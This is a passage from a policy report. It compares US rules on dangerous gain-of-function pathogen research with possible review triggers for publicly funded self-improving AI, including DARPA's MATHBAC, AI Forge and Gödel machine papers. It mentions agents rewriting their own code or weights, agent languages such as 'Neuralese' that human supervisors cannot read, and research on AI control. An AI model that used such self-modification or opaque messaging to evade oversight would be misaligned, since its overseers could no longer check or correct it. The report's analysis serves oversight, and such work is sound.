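Boston University received federal grants, so NIH had some standing to ask it questions. NIH might never contact a private laboratory with no grants. GAO found that HHS cannot license or regulate a new laboratory that does not plan to use or store a select agent, so HHS may not know that the laboratory exists. GAO warned that an accident could come from "unknown actors in unknown locations conducting high-risk research".

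Updates to the select agent list can also be slow. CDC took seven months to add the coronavirus hybrids after an institution volunteered its plans, although the agency thought that the release of one could cause another public health emergency and that listing them would not interfere with the COVID-19 response.

In 2016, NSABB had asked the government to consider ways of overseeing gain-of-function research of concern "regardless of funding source", whether done in the United States or by a US company elsewhere. According to U.S. Right to Know, the board still found in its draft recommendations of January 2023 that privately funded research with pandemic risks was happening largely out of sight.

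GAO's proposal was more modest. None of its three recommendations to HHS in 2023 dealt with private funding, but it repeated its 2009 advice that one federal body should regularly evaluate the country's high-containment laboratories. GAO wanted the government to find out what laboratories were doing so that HHS could judge whether it needed more authority. U.S. Right to Know overstates the proposal by describing it as a call for a body with the power to regulate all the laboratories. The White House told GAO in 2012 that it disagreed with GAO's advice, and in September 2022 National Security Council staff said they had no position on it.

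The government could learn from an evaluation how much research it was missing, but an evaluation would not allow it to stop a dangerous experiment. To stop one, it would need powers like those in the select agent law, which apply regardless of who funds the research. Doing an evaluation first makes less sense for self-improving AI, because private companies are already known to fund most of the leading work.

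## The 2026 ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research

P3CO let HHS pay for the creation of a dangerous pathogen if reviewers thought the benefits justified the risks. President Trump moved away from that approach on 5 May 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14292. The order required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" (DGOF) in countries such as China and to suspend it elsewhere until OSTP issued a new policy. Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that an earlier draft would have banned federal funding for all such research at once. OSTP was supposed to issue the policy by 2 September 2025 but did not approve it until 20 July 2026. In the meantime, NIH had to apply the order's definition itself.

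### The projects NIH suspended in 2025

Research counted as DGOF if it sought or achieved one of seven outcomes, such as making a disease-causing agent more transmissible, and if it could have "significant societal consequences". In its *Implementation Update* (2025), a notice of 18 June, NIH said it would terminate existing projects that met this definition if they were in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. Grantees had until 30 June to search their own work for projects that NIH had missed. NIH would not accept requests for exceptions, although about half of the projects caught by the 2014 pause had received one.

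In July NIH suspended funding for 40 projects, according to Britschgi. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, put the total at more than 40 and counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards. It also cites a letter, obtained by Science, in which NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension, though NIH may never have suspended them. A Chinese article from September 2026, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), still puts the number of paused projects at 40.

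NIH's leaders and staff disagreed about who should decide which projects counted as dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. According to an NIH post on X, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the director's office asked NIAID for every project that could potentially fall under the definition, and NIAID staff drew up a list but then removed the projects they judged not to be DGOF. NIH called the removals inappropriate and said that Memoli had ordered staff to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group, citing The Washington Post, says that Memoli overrode agency experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the experts had considered safe.

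The two accounts are compatible, and the dispute is over whether the experts should have had a say. NIH defended the pause as temporary and said officials would make a final determination under the new policy. But the June notice covered projects "meeting the definition", and somebody has to judge whether a project meets it. The pause has also lasted about 17 months so far.

Tuberculosis researchers thought the list was far too broad. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Some were meant to weaken the bacterium. The American Society for Microbiology complained to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the agency had stopped experiments that had been standard and safe for more than 40 years (ASM, 2025). NIH's reading had some basis,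 because a scientist who makes a resistant strain to find the gene responsible does confer resistance. But the requirement for significant societal consequences should have excluded much of this work, and NIH seems to have given that requirement little weight.

Some critics of gain-of-function research complained instead that the list left out too much. Almost none of the 40 projects involved viruses, and Ebright told Britschgi that virology programme officers had "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting their own projects. He said dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses should have been on the list. If he is right, Memoli's order did not solve the problem, since it could only restore projects that staff had listed in the first place. No independent count exists to test his claim. But one list could well include too much tuberculosis research and too little virology,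 especially when different officials apply a broad definition in a few weeks. A funder that sorted its existing AI grants the same way could easily make both mistakes.

### The seven outcomes

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF). Work on a microbe or toxin falls under the ban if it aims at, produces, or carries a "substantial risk" of producing one of seven outcomes, and is also capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

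The outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the old DURC policies, from making an agent more harmful to recreating one that has died out. The old policies counted defeating immunity or a vaccine only if there was no medical or agricultural reason for it, and the new policy drops that condition. The new policy also counts it as making an agent more harmful to create mirror organisms, which are engineered microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In theory they could threaten all life on Earth, although 虎嗅网 reports that scientists disagree about the ban.

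The DURC policies called for a review, not a ban, and applied only to listed agents and toxins. The 2026 policy has no list and covers any microbe or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, or damage equipment or natural resources.

This wide definition covers a lot of ordinary laboratory work. The university that worried in 2024 about reviewing every strain of E. coli now has to rely on the phrase about societal consequences, instead of an agent list, to exclude them. The U.S. Government's two examples of such consequences are an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system can't function properly and a loss of trade in an important farm product. But the phrase also covers substantial harm to the economy, national security or the environment, and the harm can come from information alone. Researchers must consider risks that are "biological, physical,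 technological, informational, epistemic, etc."

A footnote adds that any contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, should be weighed against the potential harm. The definition therefore includes a judgement about harms and benefits, which makes it hard for a scientist to know in advance whether an experiment is legal to fund. The policy also does not specify which organism to compare the altered one with, a question on which NIAID and its critics disagreed over the Wuhan viruses.

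### Prohibited and "potential" research

Agencies may still fund "potential DGOF research", meaning research that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and in serious harm to society. The U.S. Government defines "potential" more carefully than HHS ever defined "reasonably anticipated". For research to qualify, experts in the field must expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". They don't need to be confident it will happen, but a technically possible yet highly unlikely outcome doesn't count.

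This is an improvement, but it only settles the lower boundary. The policy does not say when a non-trivial likelihood becomes a "substantial risk", the point above which it prohibits funding. The bird flu experiments of 2011 are easy to classify because the researchers set out to make the virus spread through the air between mammals. A project that moves genes between two strains to see what happens is much harder to classify.

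The instructions for work already under way are even more confusing. A scientist whose project has not gone through the extra review should stop if it "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research". Read literally, this applies even to a project that only might count as potential DGOF research.

Reviewers cannot approve DGOF research, even in a laboratory with excellent containment. They can approve a project only if they are satisfied that it is not DGOF research. Applicants must therefore write a risk mitigation plan that changes the experiments to ensure no DGOF research takes place and adds safeguards such as cybersecurity and limits on laboratory access. The definitions section also says the plan cannot be used to allow even potential DGOF research. This conflicts with the policy's main table, which permits such research after review. The drafters probably meant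 that the changes to the experiments should remove the danger altogether.

### Attestations and the new review body

Before applying for funding, the principal investigator must decide whether the proposed work is DGOF or potential DGOF and confirm the decision in writing. If it may be either, the investigator and the university's review entity complete an initial risk-benefit analysis before submitting the proposal. They write the full assessment and the mitigation plan only if an agency is considering funding the project, which avoids the wasted effort that universities complained about in 2013.

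The institution separately attests that it has evaluated the proposal and that the investigator's answer is correct. A named official must certify that every application is accurate. The review entity needs at least five members, as under the DURC policy. The U.S. Government encourages institutions to include local residents, as Boston University's biosafety committee does.

The funding agency then checks the attestations and looks for research the applicants should have declared. It sends potential DGOF proposals to the Independent Third-Party Review Body (ITPRB), a single body for all federal agencies. Its members are to be officials and experts in fields including microbiology, medicine, biosafety, law enforcement, ethics and national security. The ITPRB should normally give its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the materials.

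Agency heads can request a 30-day review if the benefits exceed the risks and the research either responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who advised NIH on drafts of the policy until the agency let him go in August 2025, told Britschgi that officials had argued about whether agencies should be able to bypass the process for national security. The final version lets them request the faster review but not skip the process.

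The ITPRB may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year. HHS had nothing like this under P3CO. If the ITPRB has enough staff, the audits could show how often researchers and universities miss research that should be reviewed.

After a project is funded, the review entity must check at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan. If the work may have become DGOF, the investigator must stop it immediately and notify the funder, the review entity and the institution's named official within 24 hours. The fixed deadline is useful because NIH and EcoHealth argued for years about what "immediately" meant. But the person who runs the experiment still has to notice the problem and report it.

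### Foreign research, private money and penalties

The policy bans federal funding for any life-science research in a country of concern, or elsewhere abroad by an institution or individual of concern, even if the experiment is harmless. Intelligence, agriculture, health and State Department officials are to publish a list of these countries and entities. For research in other countries, the funding agency must judge whether the foreign institution meets US safety standards.

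An institution that receives federal life-science money must evaluate all its life-science research and report each year any DGOF or potential DGOF work that it funds from other sources. If this rule had existed in 2022, Boston University would have had to evaluate its hybrid coronavirus experiment, even though no NIH grant paid for it. The university could still have gone ahead with its own money, because the ban applies only to federal funding. Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, and are warned that not doing so may affect their chances of getting federal money or contracts later.

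The policy places few requirements on AI used in biology. It does not prohibit purely computational research unless an entity of concern is involved, but its rules apply if a proposal includes making or modifying an organism that came out of such research. OSTP will also convene an interagency group to monitor developments involving both AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration chose monitoring over a funding ban.

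Violators can lose their current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Agencies may treat a researcher's violation as the institution's. Recipients must also agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, so a recipient that falsely attests to compliance could face a fraud case as well as lose its grant.

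The most severe provision covers failure to "recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research". A scientist who honestly misreads a surprising result could face the same five-year penalty as one who hides it. Researchers will probably declare more borderline work or avoid it.

### How the policy differs from P3CO

| | P3CO, 2017 | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for review | Work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an ePPP | Work with a non-trivial chance of one of seven outcomes and serious harm to society |
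| Exemptions | Natural pathogens, surveillance, vaccine development | No blanket exemption, but benefits to medical countermeasures count |
| Who refers | The funding agency | The researcher and institution, then the agency |
| Who reviews | A group of HHS officials | One body of officials and subject experts for all agencies |
| What reviewers can approve | ePPP work, if they accept the risks and safeguards | Only work that is not DGOF |
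| Force of the result | Disputed, with the agency making the final decision | A "final recommendation" to an agency that may not fund DGOF |
| Publication | Brief accounts of the projects, without members' names | Yearly public report on recommendations, and members' names |

The policy leaves some doubt about whether the ITPRB's findings are binding. If the ITPRB concludes that a project is DGOF, the ban should prevent the agency from funding it. But the ITPRB only makes recommendations, and the policy does not specify what happens if the agency disagrees about the definition. An agency can also decline to fund a project that the ITPRB has cleared.

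The new body should be more independent than the committee within NIAID that controlled referrals under P3CO, though the funding agencies are responsible for setting it up. The White House will also have a strong influence, because the Executive Office of the President must clear every agency's implementation plan. That could make agencies more consistent, but it could also lead to more disputes like the one over Memoli's list if political appointees and scientists interpret the definition differently.

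The policy requires the ITPRB, on publication, to provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but does not specify to whom. HHS presumably intends to publish the names, since it has called the body "public-facing".

### The missed deadlines

Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish the ITPRB. In early December, HHS's page on research reviews still listed no reviews under the new policy. ASPR said there that a Federally Funded Research and Development Center would run the ITPRB to protect its independence. Such centres are outside organisations that do research for the government under long-term agreements. ASPR did not name the centre or any members, and promised more details "at a later date".

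The policy gives two deadlines for guidance. One section allows agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, and another requires guidance for institutions within 120 days, by 17 November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), its July notice to grantees, uses the shorter deadline. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes that includes NIH notices up to 16 November, tells researchers to keep watching for the guidance. Those notices end a day before the deadline, so the list does not prove that NIH missed it, but no sign of the guidance has appeared since.

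Universities have until mid-January to set up their review entities and train researchers. Some have started without the guidance. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* already tells staff that potential DGOF work needs review by the university and by "a sponsor's own" third-party body. This is a small misunderstanding that guidance could have prevented, since the policy creates a single third-party body for all agencies.

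The delay matters most for the projects suspended in 2025. According to NIH's July notice, the suspension will end only when both the guidance and the review body exist. Until then, the scientists cannot get a decision even if their work is plainly harmless. If all 40 projects go to the ITPRB, it will start with ten times as many cases as HHS reviewed in the seven years of P3CO.

### What the pauses have cost

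Evidence of harm from the suspensions comes mostly from the people affected. Treatment Action Group says the suspensions threatened jobs and university budgets in ten states, and notes that tuberculosis kills more people worldwide than any other disease caused by a single infectious agent. ASM told NIH that the suspensions had halted the development of new tuberculosis drugs, diagnostics and treatments, and could drive researchers out of the field.

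Neither group measured how much longer a particular drug or test would take to develop, and many of the suspended studies were basic research whose practical benefits were years away. Still, a laboratory that cannot do its main experiments for 17 months will probably lose staff. The 2014 pause caused similar disruption. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported at the time that the pause surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed. Two of the flu projects then waited more than four years for their money.

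These problems result from stopping work before anyone is available to review it. An agency could avoid most of them by appointing reviewers first, or by exempting low-risk projects until they are in place.

### The case for the ban

When Trump signed the order, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued that this research "does not protect us from pandemics" and that an accidental leak could cause one. If he is right about both, better containment is a poor answer, because the public takes a risk and gets no benefit. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition on the work.

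In ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, HHS also argues that one clear standard will replace several complex and subjective policies, and that attestations at each stage will make everyone involved accountable. It expects an independent body to restore public trust.

The first argument depends on disputed evidence, since GAO's experts disagreed on whether such research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. That disagreement is a reasonable basis for requiring strong justification for each project, but a weaker one for refusing them all. The administrative argument is better supported, since GAO had criticised P3CO for undefined terms, missed referrals and secrecy, and the new policy at least tries to address all three. The claim of a single clear standard is the least convincing.

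### Objections from scientists and biosecurity specialists

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, thinks the policy's wording could let agencies apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) also quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, who believes the policy is "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease.

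Gronvall's claim about the government's intentions is hard to prove, and HHS denies wanting to impede research, but the penalties make the chilling effect plausible. Lipsitch's concern is easier to check against the text. An agency that takes "substantial risk" to mean near certainty could send almost everything to the ITPRB as merely potential DGOF. Another agency could refuse routine tuberculosis research if it reads the phrase the way Memoli's office read the 2025 definition.

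ASM (2026) calls the line between DGOF and potential DGOF "ambiguous as written" and warns that banning broad areas of research would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the policy was a step toward holding other countries to US standards (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). For research in the US, he would rather the government invested in facilities and training so that scientists could do the work safely.

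Vague wording, already the main complaint about P3CO, does more damage in a ban. Under P3CO, an official who wrongly classed a project as ePPP research sent it for an extra review, and the reviewers could still approve it. Now a project wrongly classed as DGOF loses its funding. The ITPRB could correct such mistakes if agencies sent it every doubtful case, but the policy requires them to send only potential DGOF.

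### A review board set up by law

A president can replace this policy as easily as Trump replaced the last one. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board by statute, so only Congress could abolish it. Senator Rand Paul reported the bill to the full Senate without amendment on 17 September 2025.

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists it among options for independently reviewing, or banning, federally funded gain-of-function research. Britschgi argues that only an act of Congress can create a truly independent public overseer, outside the departments that fund the work. By that standard, the ITPRB is a compromise, since it will work outside NIH but owes its existence to the agencies whose proposals it will review.

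A board that controls federal grants would still have no power over laboratories that don't apply for them. A footnote in the 2026 policy states that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by US organisations would need further legislation. The policy leaves it to an interagency working group to explore how to manage the risks of privately funded research.

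## Public programmes that pay for self-improving AI

A federal funding rule for self-improving AI would miss most private laboratories, as the pathogen rules do, but it would still apply to some research. In April 2026 DARPA invited proposals for a programme whose second phase is meant to have AI agents rewrite their own code. DARPA's *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026) sets out the programme's aims, payments and selection criteria, which makes it a good test of what a funder's rule would cover.

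### What MATHBAC pays for

MATHBAC is about groups of AI agents that work together on scientific problems, such as identifying a molecule from its spectrum. Designers now decide largely by trial and error which agents exchange messages and what they share. DARPA wants a mathematical theory of why some arrangements work better, and software that uses the theory to find good ones. In its answers to applicants' questions, DARPA (2026) wrote that a proposal offering better performance without new theory would not fit the programme. On its programme page, *MATHBAC*, DARPA describes the goal more boldly, as agent platforms that "systematically improve/evolve to transform the nature of scientific discovery for defense".

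In the first phase, which lasts 16 months, some teams study how agents communicate and others study how agents can draw general principles from data. The second group's agents must rediscover a known scientific law using only literature that predates it, and then find a new one. The agents stay fixed, which DARPA defines as not changing during or after a "campaign" (one attempt at a problem). Teams may still replace one agent with another, or start with agents they have already fine-tuned (trained further for a particular job).

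The agents would start to change in the 18-month second phase. DARPA gives these examples of "agent self-evolution":

- fine-tuning the agents according to how well they perform;
- updating the knowledge that the agents share;
- changing how they communicate;
- splitting an agent into several specialists;
- creating new agents and adding them to the group.

The changes could happen between campaigns or during one. The agents would determine "what, when, how, and where to evolve", guided by rewards for goals such as finishing sooner or using less energy. DARPA says the pressure to improve AI platforms now falls on their developers, and that it wants to shift this pressure to the agents.

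In the second phase, agents may also develop their own specialised languages. DARPA compares the possible result to "Neuralese", the machine language in *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. People could find such messages hard to check. Teams must propose a way to confirm that the receiving agent has understood a message, but that would not tell a human supervisor what the message meant. The first phase is stricter because a human expert must be able to interpret the scientific principles that the agents find.

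Whether any of this is recursive depends on what the agents change. The test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. An agent that fine-tunes itself on chemistry may get better at chemistry without getting better at planning its next round of training. It would pass the test if it rewrote the code that does the planning. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and other agents that act in physical or simulated worlds, found that most of the work it reviewed achieved self-improvement but few systems made a recursive change.

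DARPA lets the teams choose their method. It plans to issue instructions for second-phase proposals only once the first phase is well under way. If work began on the planned date of 15 September 2026, DARPA would make the second-phase awards by about January 2028. It does not appear to have announced any winners yet.

### The checks DARPA makes before an award

DARPA ranks proposals on four criteria: scientific and technical merit, contribution to its mission, price, and the team's experience. To show technical merit, applicants must identify "major technical risks" and explain how they will reduce them. In context, these are mostly risks that the method will not work. None of the criteria covers misuse of the agents or loss of control over them, so a more powerful form of self-evolution would probably help a proposal's score.

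DARPA's security review assesses only the senior and key staff, for signs of undue foreign influence. It is separate from the scientific review and is completed before the final award. DARPA could add a review of the research's dangers at the same point, and consider publication as part of it. DARPA expects most of the work to be unclassified and free to publish, and other groups could apply a published method for self-evolving agents to much stronger models.

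The first-phase awards are other transactions of up to $2 million each. Applicants receive a model agreement and may suggest changes, which DARPA can reject. DARPA could include a duty to stop and report in the model agreement, though some teams would probably try to negotiate a weaker one.

DARPA would find such a duty easier to enforce than NIAID did with EcoHealth. It pays for completed milestones rather than in advance, requires quarterly technical reports and expects to visit each team at least once per phase. More importantly, an independent verification team will set its own test problems, so DARPA will not have to take the researchers' word for their results. The communication-protocol teams must also give the verification team data from their agents' messages and internal workings. The verification team's present job is to measure things like success rates and speed, but it could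 use the same access to check whether agents had passed a safety limit.

The timing of the review would be harder to get right. First-phase proposals must describe how the agents might later evolve, so reviewers would know of the plan from the start. But they would see only a draft that assumes the first phase succeeds, and the full proposals for self-evolving agents come later. By the end of the first phase, the data teams must also deliver an "Orchestrator", a tool that selects material for fine-tuning the agents or updates their shared memory. DARPA calls it the precursor to the main goal of the second phase. DARPA may then fund the second phase by modifying the existing award, so a rule that applied only to new awards could fail to trigger a review when the agents begin to change themselves. The funder would need to review the project again between phases.

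### AI Forge and the Genesis Mission

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at US universities, runs a very different programme with DARPA called AI Forge. It pays for university research on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them withstand deliberate attacks. NSF says the control research should produce strong evidence that a model's behaviour stays within limits, and prepare for keeping human control over more capable systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, is also involved.

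The programme began with 15 research problems, which the organisers will revise every six months. In its report on these problems, DARPA (2026) says the programme should complement commercial research and make it practical for leading AI companies to invest in these areas. In a notice of 1 June, DARPA (2026) asked universities to describe what they could contribute, and it received nearly 130 responses, according to its *AI Forge*. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, the portal where universities join, lists the first round of proposals as closed.

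A forum of companies, universities and government agencies chooses, funds and manages the projects, and a non-profit administers the forum. The arrangement gives researchers access to models and computers that few universities could afford. But the companies could help choose research that tests their own models, so a risk review run by the forum would not be fully independent. The six-month revisions are a better precedent for a funder's rule, because any list of risky AI methods would soon need updating.

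President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. According to NSF's *Unleashing a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery through the Genesis Mission*, the Department of Energy is to connect supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and scientific data in one platform, and to apply AI to an initial list of 26 national problems in science and technology. DARPA's MATHBAC announcement lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the Department of Energy's partners.

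Most Genesis projects would use AI to study other subjects. NSF, for example, wants proposals for partly or fully autonomous laboratories in fields from biology to materials science. An agent that designs a better battery in such a laboratory is not improving itself. But a team with access to the same supercomputers could use them to search for better ways to train AI, so that access may matter more to a risk reviewer than the programme's official purpose.

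### Public money behind published systems

Much of the published work on self-improving agents takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version of itself on programming tasks instead. It edits the code around a fixed language model and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Canadian public bodies helped pay for it through a research council grant, support for AI professors and computing resources that Ontario and the federal government partly funded.

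European public money has supported a newer version. Most systems of this type use a fixed test to decide which agents survive. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judges improve as well. One judge stays fixed during each stage of the search, and a challenger replaces it only by scoring better on a fixed set of human or objective answers. On one programming test, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort passed 82.1% of the tasks held back from the search, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with a fixed judge. The team acknowledges support from the European Research Council, Germany's innovation agency SPRIND and Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, along with Google and NVIDIA.

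*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes self-improving coding agents that ran on publicly funded German supercomputers. In the United States, the Army Research Office and the Air Force supported *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), in which a model writes the data and instructions for its own further training. The Air Force paid through a cooperative agreement instead of a grant.

A paper's acknowledgements identify its funder but do not show how much the funder paid or what the researchers had proposed. A professor may win a grant for work on efficient machine learning and turn to self-improving agents two years later. NIH had a similar problem when the summary of a large mpox project left out its gene-transfer experiments. An AI funder would therefore have to review the original proposals and also ask researchers about new directions in their progress reports.

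The Red Queen agents also ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a commercial model that no public funder had paid to develop. A European funder could attach conditions to the experiment but not to the model. When OpenAI releases a stronger model, the same code may become more capable without a new grant application.

### Support other than grants

Computing time may be the most useful form of public support for this work. Researchers funded by NSF under the Genesis call can apply to use the Genesis platform and the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and other resources. The operator of a public supercomputer can see how much each project uses and cut off its access, so it can act faster than a funder that relies on a yearly report.

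Governments also provide data, models and staff. AI Forge offers advanced models. According to DARPA, MATHBAC teams receive test problems from the verification team and can hire experts from national laboratories as subcontractors if they show that those experts are uniquely qualified. NSF's Genesis call encourages research fellowships with practical training at federal facilities.

The legal form of an award is a poor guide to whether a rule should apply. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract* (2026) calls the same award a "contract" in its headline and a "grant" in its first paragraph. A rule that covered only grants would exclude MATHBAC, DARPA's most relevant programme, which uses neither grants nor contracts.

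Several funders may also share one project. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), a study of how coding agents can work on the same software, credits a public computing centre in Texas. Part of the work took place in a laboratory supported by NSF, the Navy, the Army and the defence company Lockheed Martin. Each funder might consider its share of the project too small to make a review its responsibility. One solution would be for the team to notify all its public supporters whenever one of them requires a review.

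### Four possible triggers

A funder would still have to decide which proposals to review. To make that choice, biologists have used lists of pathogens and definitions based on effects. For AI, the main candidates are a list of methods, a measured level of capability, a limit on computing power and a test of the intended effect. The comparison below applies these to MATHBAC and to a hypothetical AI Forge project in which a university tests whether a monitoring tool can keep a leading company's model within set limits.

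| Trigger | MATHBAC, fixed agents | MATHBAC, self-evolving agents | AI Forge control project |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of methods, including agents that rewrite their own code | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it, unless the model can modify itself |
| Measured capability | Depends on the starting model | Depends on the starting model and what the funder tests | Probably catches it |
| Computing limit | Misses it | Probably misses it | May catch it |
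| Intended effect | Catches the Orchestrator work | Catches it if the changes are recursive | Misses it, unless self-improving agents do the research |

#### A list of methods

A list of techniques would be the easiest trigger for applicants to understand, and a funder could start with DARPA's examples of self-evolution. But those examples include fine-tuning, which is routine in machine learning. Listing it would subject hospital researchers who adapt a model to read X-rays to review, while omitting it would exempt an agent that improves itself entirely by fine-tuning.

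The list would also miss new methods until somebody updated it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. In one conversation, the model diagnosed its own failures and changed some of these parameters, which significantly improved its performance on new problems. It did this without a training run or gradients, the calculations that ordinary training uses to adjust a model. A list of training methods would probably not have included this method.

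Searching proposals for the phrase "recursive self-improvement" would work even less well. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites a system called ECG-RSI, which applies the label to electrocardiograms. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that researchers now also use the term for loops that improve software outside the model while the model stays the same. DARPA prefers the phrase "agentic self-evolution", so the search could find ECG-RSI and miss MATHBAC.

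#### A measured level of capability

AI companies use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. IFP suggests using careful analysis to set similar thresholds for the activities in automated AI research that are most likely to cause severe harm. It leaves open whether these thresholds should depend on the speed of the research or the kind of capability involved.

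A funder reviewing a proposal has no finished system to test. It could test the model the team plans to start with, but commercial models improve so quickly that a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. IFP reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. If that continued throughout MATHBAC's 34 months, the length would increase about 29-fold. By the end, ordinary models could reach a threshold that seemed alarming at the start, and every project using a current model would need review. The AI Forge project would need review from the start because it has to use a powerful model to test whether the monitoring tool works.

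Measuring how much a project improves its starting model would avoid some of these problems, but the result depends on the comparison. In the study by Iacob and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra alone passed 68.8% of the held-out tasks at low reasoning effort, and the evolved agent passed 82.1%, a gain of 13.3 percentage points. At high effort, the model passed 83.0% and the agent 85.7%, a gain of 2.7 points. A ten-point limit would stop the project at low effort but allow it at high effort. NIAID and its critics had a similar problem choosing which virus to compare with the Wuhan hybrids.

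A threshold would work better as an award condition than as a trigger for review, because the funder could measure the system as it developed. The condition would have to specify the starting model, the test and the settings in advance, and the test would have to measure the ability to improve AI. MATHBAC's verification team will measure how well agents solve scientific problems, which may be weak evidence of that ability.

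#### A computing limit

MATHBAC applicants must estimate their computing needs for each month of the first phase, so DARPA could apply a computing limit immediately. It is unlikely that any team would exceed it, because two million dollars would not pay to train a leading model and DARPA lets teams use open or commercial models instead. The runs in Prime Intellect's study of autonomous AI research were also small by industry standards.

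The AI Forge project could exceed the same limit, because the programme offers university teams computing on the scale that leading companies use. A computing limit could therefore require review of research on controlling AI but not of agents that rewrite their own code. It would make more sense for projects that train large models from scratch, but few public grants are large enough to fund them.

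#### The intended effect

A funder could instead ask whether a project aims to make an AI system better at improving itself or its successors, or is likely to do so. This test matches the real concern more closely than the other triggers. It would cover the Orchestrator even while MATHBAC's agents were still fixed, because the tool is meant to decide how agents should learn. It would exclude the UCLA project, which is developing an AI co-author for pure mathematics, unless the team also planned for the system to improve itself.

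Ordinary automation is harder to separate from self-improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that agents already do much of the engineering in machine learning, write software for AI chips, run experiments and draft papers. In most such work, the agents produce a better model or program, but the process that produced it stays the same. A funder could exclude these projects by requiring that the improvement carry over into the next round of research.

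Even then, reviewers would have to judge how likely the research was to contribute to self-improvement. The study of coding agents that share software could help any group of agents work together, including agents that do AI research. If a possible contribution were enough, the funder might have to review much of computer science. If the contribution had to be "substantial", NSF and DARPA could interpret the word differently, as agencies could with HHS's "reasonably anticipated". Applicants would also influence the judgement by how they described their work. DARPA requires MATHBAC teams to explain how their agents would evolve, but a team applying to a programme without that requirement could truthfully present similar agents as a tool for chemistry and say little about how the agents change themselves.

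Safety research should not be automatically exempt from review. The nine Anthropic agents that worked on supervising stronger models had a safety goal, but they were also doing AI research with little human help. A blanket exemption like the one HHS gave vaccine development would let any team avoid review by describing its aim as safety. IFP wants companies to move resources towards making automated research safer, and a slow review could discourage that work. A quick check of what the agents can change and which outside systems they can reach would delay most safety projects very little.

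The most workable trigger for review might combine a method with an effect, as the DURC policies combined a list of biological agents with a list of outcomes. A project would need review if an AI system could make lasting changes to its own code, weights, memory or tools, and those changes were likely to affect how it made later improvements. This rule would exclude the agent that tunes a hospital's X-ray model and the usual AI Forge project. It would also miss an agent that never changes itself but discovers a better way to train its successor, as the agents in Prime Intellect's study were trying to do. Adding successors to the rule would cover that case, but it would also require review of many ordinary projects to improve AI training.

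## Ethics reviews already tied to AI research money

DARPA's selection criteria for MATHBAC don't cover the harm that self-evolving agents might do. Some other funders of AI research consider harm before they award money. Since 2020, Stanford University has released some of its own AI grants only after a faculty panel has reviewed each project's risks with the researchers. The European Union checks the ethics of projects it is about to fund, and Congress has told NSF to consider harms when it judges proposals. China requires ethics reviews of AI research regardless of who funds it, and some projects need a second review by outside experts.

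### How the Stanford review works

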